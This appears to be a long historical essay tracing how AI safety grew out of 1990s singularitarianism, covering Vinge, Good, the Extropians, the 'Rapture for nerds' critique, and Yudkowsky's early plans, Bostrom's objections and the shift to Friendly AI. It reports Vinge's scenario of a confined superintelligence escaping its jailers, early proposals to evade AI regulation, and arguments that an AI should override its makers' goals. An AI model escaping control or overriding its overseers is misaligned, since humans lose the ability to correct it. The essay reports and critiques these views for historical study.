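# From hoping for the singularity to warning of AI catastrophe: how AI safety moved away from its singularitarian origins

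## What the singularity meant, and why critics called it a substitute for salvation

The technological singularity is a break in human history that some writers expect technology to cause, in most versions by creating intelligence greater than human. In the 1990s the idea attracted a small following, much of it on email lists, that hoped the break would come soon and end disease, ageing and death. AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, grew partly out of that following. Some people in the field now argue that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, would probably kill everyone. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist who set out as a teenager to bring about the singularity and now campaigns to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

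Critics have long argued that the singularity is a technological version of heaven, and that people believe in it for the same reasons others believe in heaven. Whether this is fair depends on what the believers expected, and their expectations differed.

### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 Yudkowsky was tired of people mashing the different meanings of "singularity" together into what he called "Singularity paste". He separated them in a short essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had co-founded and which was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

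Accelerating change is the version of the singularity put forward by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His school holds that each technological advance speeds up the next, so the coming decades will bring far more change than past decades did. Most people expect about the same amount. The school's strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, according to the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded.

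The growth curves used to predict the singularity can mislead. *Extropianism* (Munafo, 2025) gives one of several that enthusiasts used in the late 1990s to estimate its date: world population equals C / (K − year), with C at about 200 billion and K at about 2027. The formula yields 3.0 billion people for 1960, which is close to the actual figure, but it yields 200 billion for 2026 and divides by zero in 2027. Munafo also notes that such estimates put the singularity about thirty years away in 1998 and still about thirty years away in 2014.

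The event horizon school takes its idea from Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science-fiction writer. The school holds that human brains have produced all technological and social progress, and that once something smarter takes over, the results will be stranger than anything in fiction. Its strong claim is that they will be wholly unpredictable, because to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that science-fiction authors had felt this first, as "an opaque wall across the future". The label "event horizon" seems to be a later addition, since a commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that Vinge's paper never mentions event horizons or black holes.

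The chess example does not establish the strong claim, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict with great confidence that Deep Blue will win. Vinge did not hold to the strong claim consistently, since he went on to discuss at length what the world after the singularity might be like.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

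Yudkowsky, who placed himself in this school, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in a mind's intelligence leads on average to k further improvements of about the same size. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. If k is 0.9, the total never exceeds ten. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round alone brings about 117 improvements. The strong claim is that k exceeds one and that the rounds are short because they run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Good's argument establishes neither point, and the early improvements might be the easy ones, in which case k would fall as the machine improved.

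An intelligence explosion does not depend on Kurzweil's curves. Suppose that computer hardware had stopped improving in 1995 and every other technology had barely advanced since. A programmer working on those old machines writes a program slightly better than its author at designing such programs. That program designs a better successor, which designs a better one still. Whether 1995 hardware would be enough depends on how much computation intelligence needs. Conversely, chips could double in speed every two years for a century without causing an explosion if human engineers did all the design. The process does not even require AI. In Yudkowsky's own example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces.

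The core claims of the three schools support one another, as Yudkowsky granted, but their strong claims contradict one another. Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Anyone who extends it past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 is predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that minds far faster than ours will make progress only at our pace.

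If the singularity arrives on a curve, people can do little except stay alive until it comes, but if it starts with one machine that improves itself, as in Good's version, a great deal depends on who builds that machine and how. *The Intelligent Universe*, a report on the movement in the Canadian magazine *Maisonneuve*, describes Yudkowsky in the audience at futurist meetings in the early 2000s, pressing Kurzweil to say whether the change would be for the better and how anyone might influence it, which Kurzweil could not tell him. Yudkowsky's early hope and his later fear both grew out of Good's version.

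### Vinge's question about survival

Vinge presented his 1993 paper, subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In the paper's abstract, he asked whether anyone could guide events "so that we may survive".

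Vinge's answers were mostly gloomy. Laws against the research would fail, he argued, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Confining the machine would fail too. He asked readers to imagine being under house arrest with jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have almost two years to think for every minute of the jailers' time, and would eventually offer them helpful advice that also allowed the prisoner to escape. Rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces would offer a safer route, but he admitted that he had not found one.

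Vinge called human extinction "one possibility" and suspected it was not the scariest. He also pictured minds roughly equal to ours serving as components in larger systems, with a single-minded dedication that we would now treat as mental illness. At the other extreme, he counted immortality among the most extravagant hopes he could think of. He had doubts even about that, because after a few thousand years a mind that never grew would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person.

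The fear of ultraintelligent machines is as old as the hope for them. Good acknowledged the danger briefly when he wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued this, and thought such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

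### The Extropians

Most of the people who took up these ideas in the 1990s were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. An early and conspicuous group, the Extropians, gathered in California around the philosopher Max More, with a journal called *Extropy* and a busy email list. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel explained that "extropy" is meant as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, not a physical quantity. More's principles included boundless expansion, self-transformation and "dynamic optimism". *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, presented the Extropians as libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. It opened with a young man named Jay Prime Positive discussing which body he would like after uploading, or transferring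 his mind to a computer. The technology magazine Red Herring (1999) reported More and his wife, Natasha Vita-More, lamenting that a friend had persuaded Timothy Leary, the psychologist and advocate of psychedelic drugs, to regard dying as "still an acceptable choice".

People interested in the singularity debated the idea as well as celebrating it. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the argument then continued on the Extropians' list for two weeks. Yudkowsky had joined the list by November 1996, aged seventeen, and was already impatient with it. Members had talked about contacting someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, but nobody had done it. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to the person himself, explaining that "the concept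 of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people".

### "The Rapture for nerds"

Yudkowsky ended his list of schools with a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", which he offered as a parody of what outsiders believed. In the parody, some crazy nerds think an "unspecified huge nerd thing is going to happen", and it is all "geek religion". His irritation is understandable, since calling Good's argument a religion does not answer it. But people can also accept a respectable argument for reasons unrelated to its merits, and critics suspected singularitarians of doing so.

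The critics' favourite phrase, "the Rapture for nerds", came from science fiction. Its earliest documented use is in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where a character uses it to describe the singularity, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with inventing it. In popular American evangelical belief, the Rapture is the moment when Christ lifts the faithful bodily out of the world before its final troubles. Cole-Turner's *The Singularity and the Rapture* treats popular Christian authors such as Hal Lindsey as a guide to how many people picture the future, which helps to explain why the joke could be understood without explanation.

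MacLeod apparently does not claim to have coined the phrase. Charles Stross, who wrote the 2012 novel of that title with Cory Doctorow, said in an online conversation about the book that MacLeod had told him he picked the phrase up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, 2012). So the phrase dates from 1998 at the latest, and someone may have used it on a mailing list or in conversation years earlier.

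Another participant in the conversation recalled that Ellen Ngwethu says the line to mock the Outwarders, the people in the novel who gave up ordinary human life to become something more. She ridicules the expectation that technology will free a technically minded few from their bodies and leave everyone else behind. MacLeod treats the Outwarders more kindly than his heroine does, since they do transform themselves in the novel, but readers forgot this and remembered her mockery.

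### Five claims in one joke

The joke combines several accusations that could each be true or false separately. The salvation critique consists of five claims against singularitarians, people who want the singularity and work towards it.

1. *A single rupture is near.* Believers divide history into a before and an after, and expect to see the dividing line themselves. Vinge's thirty years is an example. Steady improvement, however large, would not count.

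2. *A superhuman power brings it about.* A superintelligence stands where God stood. Vinge all but invited the comparison. He wrote of a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and finished his paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension.

3. *It delivers people from death and suffering.* This is the part critics quote most readily, and Kurzweil has supplied much of the material. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites his promise that people alive after the singularity will "live as long as we want", and his forecast in 2024 that by 2029 diligent people will gain back a year of life expectancy for every year they live. In 2009 he had said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. It was not.

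4. *A small group understands this and has a special role.* Critics mean two different things by it. Silicon Valley Watcher's *is the singularity the elite geeks version of the rapture* quotes the journalist Andrew Orlowski, who saw "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship". There the few are the ones who get saved. In Maisonneuve's account of Yudkowsky, a vanguard of rationalists and scientists has to do the saving, on behalf of everyone. The first is a charge of selfishness and the second of grandiosity, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

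5. *People hold the belief because they wish it were true.* IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* starts from the observation that people in every age have longed to escape death, and asks readers to bear it in mind when they consider the singularitarians' creed. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, made the point more sharply in a remark that a participant quoted in the conversation with Stross: people who predict a utopia always predict that it will arrive before they die.

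The first four claims concern what singularitarians believe, and someone could grant all four and still think the singularity was coming. A surgeon and a faith healer may both promise that a blind patient will see, but the patient can't judge the surgeon by that resemblance. Only the fifth claim gives a reason for distrust. It is a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unreliable because its holders would have come to it whether or not it were true. It requires evidence about the believers themselves, such as whether the dates they predict fall within their own expected lifetimes, and what they did when their reasoning began to point to a conclusion that nobody would wish for.

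## 1996 to 2001: Yudkowsky's plan to bring about the singularity quickly

Yudkowsky learned about the singularity from a library copy of Vinge's book *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the Extropians' email list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reaching Vinge's sentence about a world that would pass beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his own life's work.

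In November 1996, he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" online and told the list that it would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he wrote that the essay explained why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity and offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. By 1998 he thought large parts of the essay were wrong, but he kept that goal.

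Fifteen days after announcing the essay, Yudkowsky defended himself in a thread titled "Singularity-worship". Nearly everything else he wrote in these years depends on a premise in that defence.

### The premise about moral truth

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, began with the example of someone who crosses a room to get a tissue so they can blow their nose and stop an itch, which evolution made unpleasant. Most such chains of goals end at something that evolution or our upbringing put there, with no justification. Yudkowsky defined the Meaning of Life as a self-justifying goal that would properly end the chain. He argued that this goal would hold for every mind, much as an explanation of consciousness would have to cover all conscious minds.

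He did not know what this goal was, so in the meantime he aimed to find out by creating something clever enough to know. He expected any superintelligence that questioned its own goals to reason the same way and then do whatever it found to be right, possibly overriding goals its makers had built in. On this view, rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics could backfire badly. In late December, in *Re: Goal-based AI* (1996), Yudkowsky proposed giving AIs "ethics instead of emotion" and letting them loose.

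Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, gave a "moderate probability" to the possibility that no goal justifies itself and nothing matters. He did not worry about it, because it doesn't affect the decision whether to build a superintelligence. Let p be the probability that something objectively matters. If something does, let B be the value of building a superintelligence and N the value of not building one. If nothing matters, both values are zero. The expected gain from building is then p(B − N). This is positive if B is greater than N and negative if B is less than N, whether p is 0.9 or 0.001.

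The reasoning is valid, but it allows only two possibilities. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) pointed out a third, that a goal can matter to the person who has it and to nobody else. If an AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, the AI and Fabulich could both be correct in judging the result by their own values, even if it thought the result was good and he thought it was bad. He would then have no reason to help anyone build the AI. This possibility does not cancel out, because if its probability is q, it adds a term q(b − n), where b and n are what the two outcomes are worth to the person deciding. For someone the AI would break down for parts, b is very low.

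Yudkowsky replied within hours, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), that he had since separated his AI design from objective morality. The AI needed only to assume that one of its options was "most correct", and Fabulich was welcome to add "to the AI". This explains how an AI with no initial goals might choose, but it doesn't answer Fabulich's question of why anyone else should want it to.

### Why the hurry

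Yudkowsky spread the argument for speed over several texts. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Some goals are right for every mind, whatever that mind happens to want.
2. Humans do not know which goals those are, but a superintelligence would find out and act on them.
3. Sooner or later somebody will build either a superintelligence or a weapon that can kill everyone, and nanotechnology will probably supply the weapon soon.
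4. Every year of delay makes it likelier that the weapon comes first, and people go on dying in the meantime.
5. The quickest route to a superintelligence is a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself.

It follows that people should build a seed AI as soon as they can.

Transhumanists of the time used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including weapons. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected it to lead inevitably to "a planetwide and very short war". He argued that an artificial mind, unlike a superweapon, might at least have a conscience. In a December 1999 post, *Re: purpose of AIs*, he described the purpose of AI as "ending human history before it gets ugly".

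Yudkowsky wanted to hurry partly because people would die in the meantime. About 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted his four living grandparents to survive until the singularity. But in 1998 he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he did not morally care when the singularity happened, so long as it came in the next thousand years or so. His main reason for hurrying was that he thought humanity would probably destroy itself if it waited. His case for speed therefore depended on the danger of war growing each year, and on more time to prepare not reducing the danger from AI.

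In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky gave several reasons not to try to ban nanotechnology, despite its dangers. He argued that a ban in the western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a politician persuaded to regulate nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI as well. He also thought that for every person who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably somebody who felt the reverse. He had seen arguments that an AI smarter than humans would inevitably exterminate humanity, and he saw no benefit in the two camps sabotaging each other. He wrote that suppressing the development of dangerous technologies was suicide, but he made an exception for stopping the spread of those that already existed, such as nuclear weapons.

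### The target of 2010

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a book-length plan in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he set a target of 2010 for completing the project and said that 2005 would be better. The 2010 target was his guess at the deadline for beating nanotechnology, and he stated that it was "not the most likely date". The longest section of the plan dealt with what to do if nanotechnology came first.

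By Yudkowsky's own hardware figures, the 2010 target looked ambitious. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) put the human brain at about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and noted that IBM hoped to reach 10<sup>15</sup> by 2005. If computing power doubled every two years, as he said it had for decades, closing the remaining hundredfold gap would take about thirteen years, until 2018. To finish by 2010, the project would need either a much bigger machine than IBM's or a program that needed far less computing power than a brain.

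Yudkowsky thought a program might be able to keep making itself more intelligent. In *Singularity Analysis* he treated an AI's intelligence as the product of its hardware and how efficiently its code used that hardware. A more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still on the same machine. Past what he called the Transcend Point, these gains sustain themselves, like a nuclear chain reaction in which each fission causes more than one other on average. He expected a seed AI to stall below human level for a while because it could tune its code but not understand its own design. Once it understood its design, he expected it to jump past human level without stopping.

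Max More, the Extropians' founder, was sure that human-level AI would come, but did not see why drastically superhuman AI should follow immediately. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised in Hanson's 1998 debate, and strengthened it by noting that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at that level. He answered that human brains do not redesign themselves, so the level at which they got stuck is poor evidence about a system that does. The reply is fair, but it only removes a reason to expect a limit, and Yudkowsky conceded several times that More could be right.

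The Plan was to develop ordinary business software first and build up to the seed AI. Volunteers would write an open-source framework for AI, called Aicore, and a new programming language, Flare. The first products would find bugs and make programs cheaper to write. Companies would adopt them to save money, an industry would form around them, and the project would use the industry's improvements. Eventually a small team would run the "Last Program" on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky admitted that Flare's design was unfinished and that by describing it he was committing "aggravated vaporware". Flare's developers gave up on it in 2003.

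Yudkowsky also worried about how the public would react. He wrote that the safest path required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians and no interest from television broadcasters, which he thought was probably too much to ask. He expected opponents to accuse the project of plotting to end humanity "regardless of whether or not we admit to it".

Yudkowsky's argument for speed also led him to oppose regulation. If every year of delay brought the war closer, a law that slowed AI down threatened everyone's life. He told readers to be ready to "move against attempts to regulate the development of AI", and to evade the regulations if they passed. He wanted the project to keep copies of its work offshore, so that it could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He also wanted it to be able to "go underground", with programmers submitting encrypted code anonymously.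 He thought a complete ban in the United States unlikely unless the singularity became a major public issue, but expected lesser measures, such as disclosure rules or an end to government funding. He had already given up the idea of running the final program across the internet, largely because it would be a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

### Going ahead even if everyone dies

Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about speed even though he had considered the possibility of extinction. In December 1996 he wrote that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether superintelligences ground us up "for spare atoms". He was confident at the time that our lives did have meaning and that we would survive.

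In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, from September 1998, Yudkowsky was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their taking humans apart. They might do it for efficiency, even if humans posed no threat. He was willing to accept that his only reward would be "a painful death" for himself, the people he loved and everybody else.

In the post, Yudkowsky was unsure whether life has meaning, whether human life in particular has any, and whether the singularity would upgrade us or kill us. He wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by these probabilities "varying between 0% and 90%", so he would have gone ahead even if he expected that everyone would probably die. The *Principles* went further. Even if we somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, he wrote, this "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god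 of destruction, "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". Dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

This is coherent, though it sounds deranged, if superintelligences find the moral truth and act on it. If nothing matters, then extinction does not matter either. If human lives matter, the superintelligence will know this and look after us. If something matters but human lives do not, the superintelligence will put our atoms to a better use, and we would agree with it if we understood. Someone who cares only about what is right therefore has no reason in any of these cases to regret building the machine. For such a person, the odds of dying indicate which case is most likely, but they cannot be a reason against going ahead.

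The argument leaves out the case in which human lives matter and the superintelligence kills us anyway. The superintelligence might fail to discover the moral truth, or might discover it and not act on it. In that case, building it would be the worst thing anyone had ever done, and the probability of extinction would matter enormously.

Yudkowsky found it helpful that the argument did not depend on the odds of extinction. Since the answer would not change his plans, he could weigh the evidence "calmly and without worry" and was not tempted to distort it. He had a point, because people do reason badly about conclusions they cannot bear. But it also meant that, short of near-certainty, the evidence could not change what he did.

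### Bostrom's objections

Three months later Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, identified the missing case in *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* (Bostrom, 1998). Yudkowsky had claimed that nobody knows what objective morality is. Bostrom thought this too strong, since everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If we already know some moral truths, we do not have to hand the whole question to a machine. And if one of them is that people now alive should get the chance to survive the singularity, that affects how hard we should push for it. Bostrom wrote that if postponing the singularity by a year would greatly improve everyone's chances, we should wait the year.

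If the singularity would have prevented all deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 55 million more people dying. About six billion people were alive at the time. Counting only those people, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points, which is a low threshold provided that waiting reduces the risk at all.

Yudkowsky (1998) answered the same day that it would not. He said he did not know that torture was wrong, only that there was at least a 90% chance that it was not right, though he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He argued that if human survival really is moral, we can rely on superintelligences to ensure it. If they are not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". If trying it showed that they were not, it would be too late to correct the mistake.

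Bostrom was not at all certain that intelligence made anyone moral, since some very intelligent people are very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise what is good, but might not be motivated to do it. He therefore argued that the makers of a superintelligence should build in strong moral drives, including one that placed great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) quoted these remarks and called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", warning that if the definition were too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for ever but forbid them to change themselves even enough to relieve their boredom, and they would scream without end. He argued that a mind with fixed values might magnify its makers' mistakes, while one searching for the truth might correct them. He put at about 1% the chance that built-in constraints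 would lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He also said that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as "torturing little children to death".

Yudkowsky had already seen that people might be unable to write down their values precisely enough for a powerful machine to act on them. At nineteen he took this as a reason not to try. Without the premise about moral truth, the same difficulty is alarming, because a machine will not have good values unless someone gives them to it.

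Bostrom (1998) conceded that a mistake in the machine's built-in values could be fatal, but thought safeguards would reduce the risk, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule its other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed climbing aboard early and getting into the driver's seat. He argued that even someone who accepted Yudkowsky's moral outlook and was unsure whether humans matter should keep them alive as a precaution. Doing so would take few of the universe's plentiful resources, and if human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a machine destroy it would be a catastrophe hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. Even if a preference for human survival were slightly immoral, Bostrom would keep it "simply because we want to survive".

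Bostrom had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky's confidence depended on a link between intelligence and goodness that he asserted but did not establish. When asked for a non-circular definition of objective morality, he suggested in *Re: Subjective Morality* (1999) "the set of choices made by an SI", a superintelligence. By that definition, anything a superintelligence does is right, even grinding us up, so the definition gives us no reason to expect that it will treat us well. By 2004, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky listed "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" among his past mistakes.

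### Apotheosis, and keeping religion out of the word

In the *Principles*, published on the same day as the Plan, Yudkowsky made working for the singularity part of the definition of a singularitarian, because he wanted people who would act. An earlier definition, by someone else, had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity.

The Principle called "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, describes what they were working for. It describes a possible "true Utopia", with endless growth for every human being and "life without bound, without end". Yudkowsky had posted nearly the same passage the previous autumn in *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999), next to a comic song in which nanotechnology creates your paradise and then is "gonna turn it into goo". The Principle also lists evils he was working to end permanently, including child abuse, poverty,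 old age and death. He wrote that he could look any cancer patient or starving beggar in the eye, and that it was "a nice feeling" to be free of the background guilt of living comfortably in the West.

This passage suits the salvation critique very well. In it, Yudkowsky describes deliverance from death and suffering, and says openly that believing in it made him feel good. But he also says that "it can never be a promise", and admits that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of us. In an April 2001 revision, he wrote that he had once equated their ethics with kindness and love but no longer knew whether this was right. He refused to hope for any paradise that went against "the ultimate good". Someone who believed in the singularity only because he wanted to live forever would have no reason to add that condition.

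*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* is better evidence on this point, because in it Yudkowsky tried to guard against wishful thinking. He wrote that a good philosophy contradicts you. He had wanted to upload his mind and explore the galaxy, and he gave up the assurance of surviving at all. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that singularitarians believe what they do because they are afraid to die. It counts less against a broader version, because religious martyrs also give up their lives for a cause that they think gives those lives meaning. In the same post, he asks whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater and so "giving meaning to all our dead ancestors", and he looks forward to a "Final Dawn".

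Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a chosen few. His Principle of "Globalism" required singularitarians to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. Anyone who hoped to upload first and leave everyone else behind was a "posthumanist", not a singularitarian. Singularitarians could seek godhood only if they thought it was available to everyone, and could expect the singularity to exterminate humanity only if they expected to die too. This is inconsistent with the picture of rich people building a lifeboat. The suspicion of grandiosity is much better founded, since Yudkowsky was offering to solve "all the problems of the world".

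Yudkowsky knew that all this might sound religious. The Principle of "Ultratechnology" says that the singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology. People could identify it with the Christian Armageddon or the Age of Kali "as long as you keep quiet about it". He wondered whether a "gag order" was too strong, and suggested instead that believers keep their terms apart. They could say that the singularity would trigger Armageddon, but not that it was Armageddon, and anyone who wanted to bring Armageddon about should call themselves an "Armageddonist". Ideally, believers would mention a religious motive at most once and then not let it show. He expected "a lot of loonies" if the movement went public, and said he was just trying to keep the word clean.

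Yudkowsky was equally tolerant of people who believed, for moral reasons, that the singularity was humanity's inevitable destiny. Such beliefs could motivate someone to join, but he did not want them to affect the engineering. Apart from that condition, the Principle is a rule about vocabulary. If everyone followed it, the movement would sound secular whatever its members privately hoped for, so an outsider could learn little about why they joined from secular language alone.

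### The founding of the Singularity Institute

The Plan had called for a nonprofit organisation with one or two full-time programmers at first, funded by foundations and later by Silicon Valley millionaires. Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded it within seven months, on 27 July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

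By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the Plan, which had proposed the institute, as obsolete. He now thought that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed, and that a private research team could therefore build one without first creating an industry. The institute did not intend to publish its code while developing it. The old strategy would serve as a fallback if the problem proved harder. That same month somebody on a mailing list asked whether the institute's purpose was to create machine intelligence or to "exercise a belief system". In a message that Atkins quoted, Yudkowsky replied "Neither", adding, "We're here to build the superintelligence."

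## 2000 to 2008: Why Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would be deadly by default

In September 2000, within two months of the Singularity Institute's founding, Yudkowsky paused work on a paper about how to program a seed AI and began what was meant to be a small companion paper about how to make one friendly, which took him eight months. When he circulated a first version the following April, Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that it was already more than twice as long as what he had written of the main paper.

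The finished version, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), is nearly as long as a book. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that makes plans in the real world and benefits people without harming them, however far it surpasses human intelligence. He no longer left the AI to discover morality unaided. He also told designers to plan for the possibility that the AI might go from its first self-improvements to superintelligence in weeks or hours and that its programmers might make fundamental philosophical errors, and to avoid even a single mistake that they could not correct afterwards.

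### Safety added to the old plan

Despite these precautions, Yudkowsky did not think the problem was very hard. He divided it into content (which decisions are friendly), acquisition (the AI's ability to learn this) and structure (the AI's desire to learn it). He thought an AI that could learn what was friendly, and wanted to, would correct its programmers' errors, so mistakes in content were only "small risks". He expected even a reckless project to spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the AI as on its friendliness. He hoped the institute would be able to look back and say that "the issue was never in doubt".

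Yudkowsky's strategy hardly changed. He argued that faster computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly, so waiting would eventually let any good hacker build an AI, and later let one arise by accident. He therefore wanted Friendly AI soon after AI became feasible. He opposed regulation because he thought Congress would probably require something that sounded safe but did not work, such as unbreakable laws of robotics, and because no court could verify that programmers had made an AI friendly. He also rejected "relinquishment", the proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that humanity give up certain technologies altogether. Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not make such a collective decision, since a humanity able to decide not to develop AI could more easily decide to end world hunger. He recommended instead picking the technology one liked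 and accelerating it.

Yudkowsky saw no good reason for a Friendly AI, once built, not to "race at maximum speed to superintelligence". He still called the result he hoped for "apotheosis", and described it in almost the same words as in *The Singularitarian Principles*.

### The story Yudkowsky told in 2008

In a series of blog posts in September 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had come to abandon this position. He wrote about his younger selves in the third person, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001", and was hard on all of them.

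As a boy, Yudkowsky divided the world into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled suspecting anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits of fishing for applause or secretly wanting to regulate it out of existence. His view began to change in 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts claimed that it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons. Some of them talked about unassailable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear bomb, and by the end of the argument he had noticed that humanity might not survive. He had already been planning to hurry AI, and he took the danger as another reason to do so.

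In 2000 Yudkowsky still believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to object. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he writes that he then realized some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He could answer that if nothing is right, respecting their preferences isn't right either, but they would still have a motive to oppose his project and support a rival one. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, and Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to pay for something he would regret. So he began to design a backup morality in case superintelligences did not work one out for themselves, which made him think for the first time about how to put a morality into a program.

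The backup also allowed Yudkowsky to change his mind very slowly. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how he conceded a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and repaired the arguments for the same plan at each step. He gave up the idea of an open-source crash programme, but the institute still planned to start coding as soon as it had the money. In 2008 he thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything that rested on the abandoned assumption.

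A science-fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write finally led him to give up the plan, according to his *My Naturalistic Awakening*. The plot involved a physical effect, with no mind behind it, that forced certain outcomes by constraining the events that led up to them. He was used to contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, and this effect gave him a third thing to compare. He realised that all three narrow the future to a small range of possible outcomes. Hardly any of the ways to arrange a kilogram of matter produce something that can see, yet natural selection produced eyes and engineers produced cameras. He called anything that narrows the future in this way an optimisation process.

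### Why more intelligence does not mean better goals

In this view, an AI has three parts. A model predicts what would follow from each available action. A utility function U scores every possible outcome. A search procedure picks the action a with the highest expected score, which is the sum over all outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o).

Making the AI more intelligent improves its predictions and search but doesn't change U. If somebody reversed the sign of U, the same machine with the same knowledge would work just as capably for the opposite result. The machine might be able to rewrite U, but it would evaluate that action using its current U, and adopting a different goal would usually score badly. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2001 with the example of Gandhi, who was free to become evil but had no reason to, given what he cared about. He meant it as reassurance that a Friendly AI would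 stay friendly, but a machine with a bad goal would keep its goal for the same reason.

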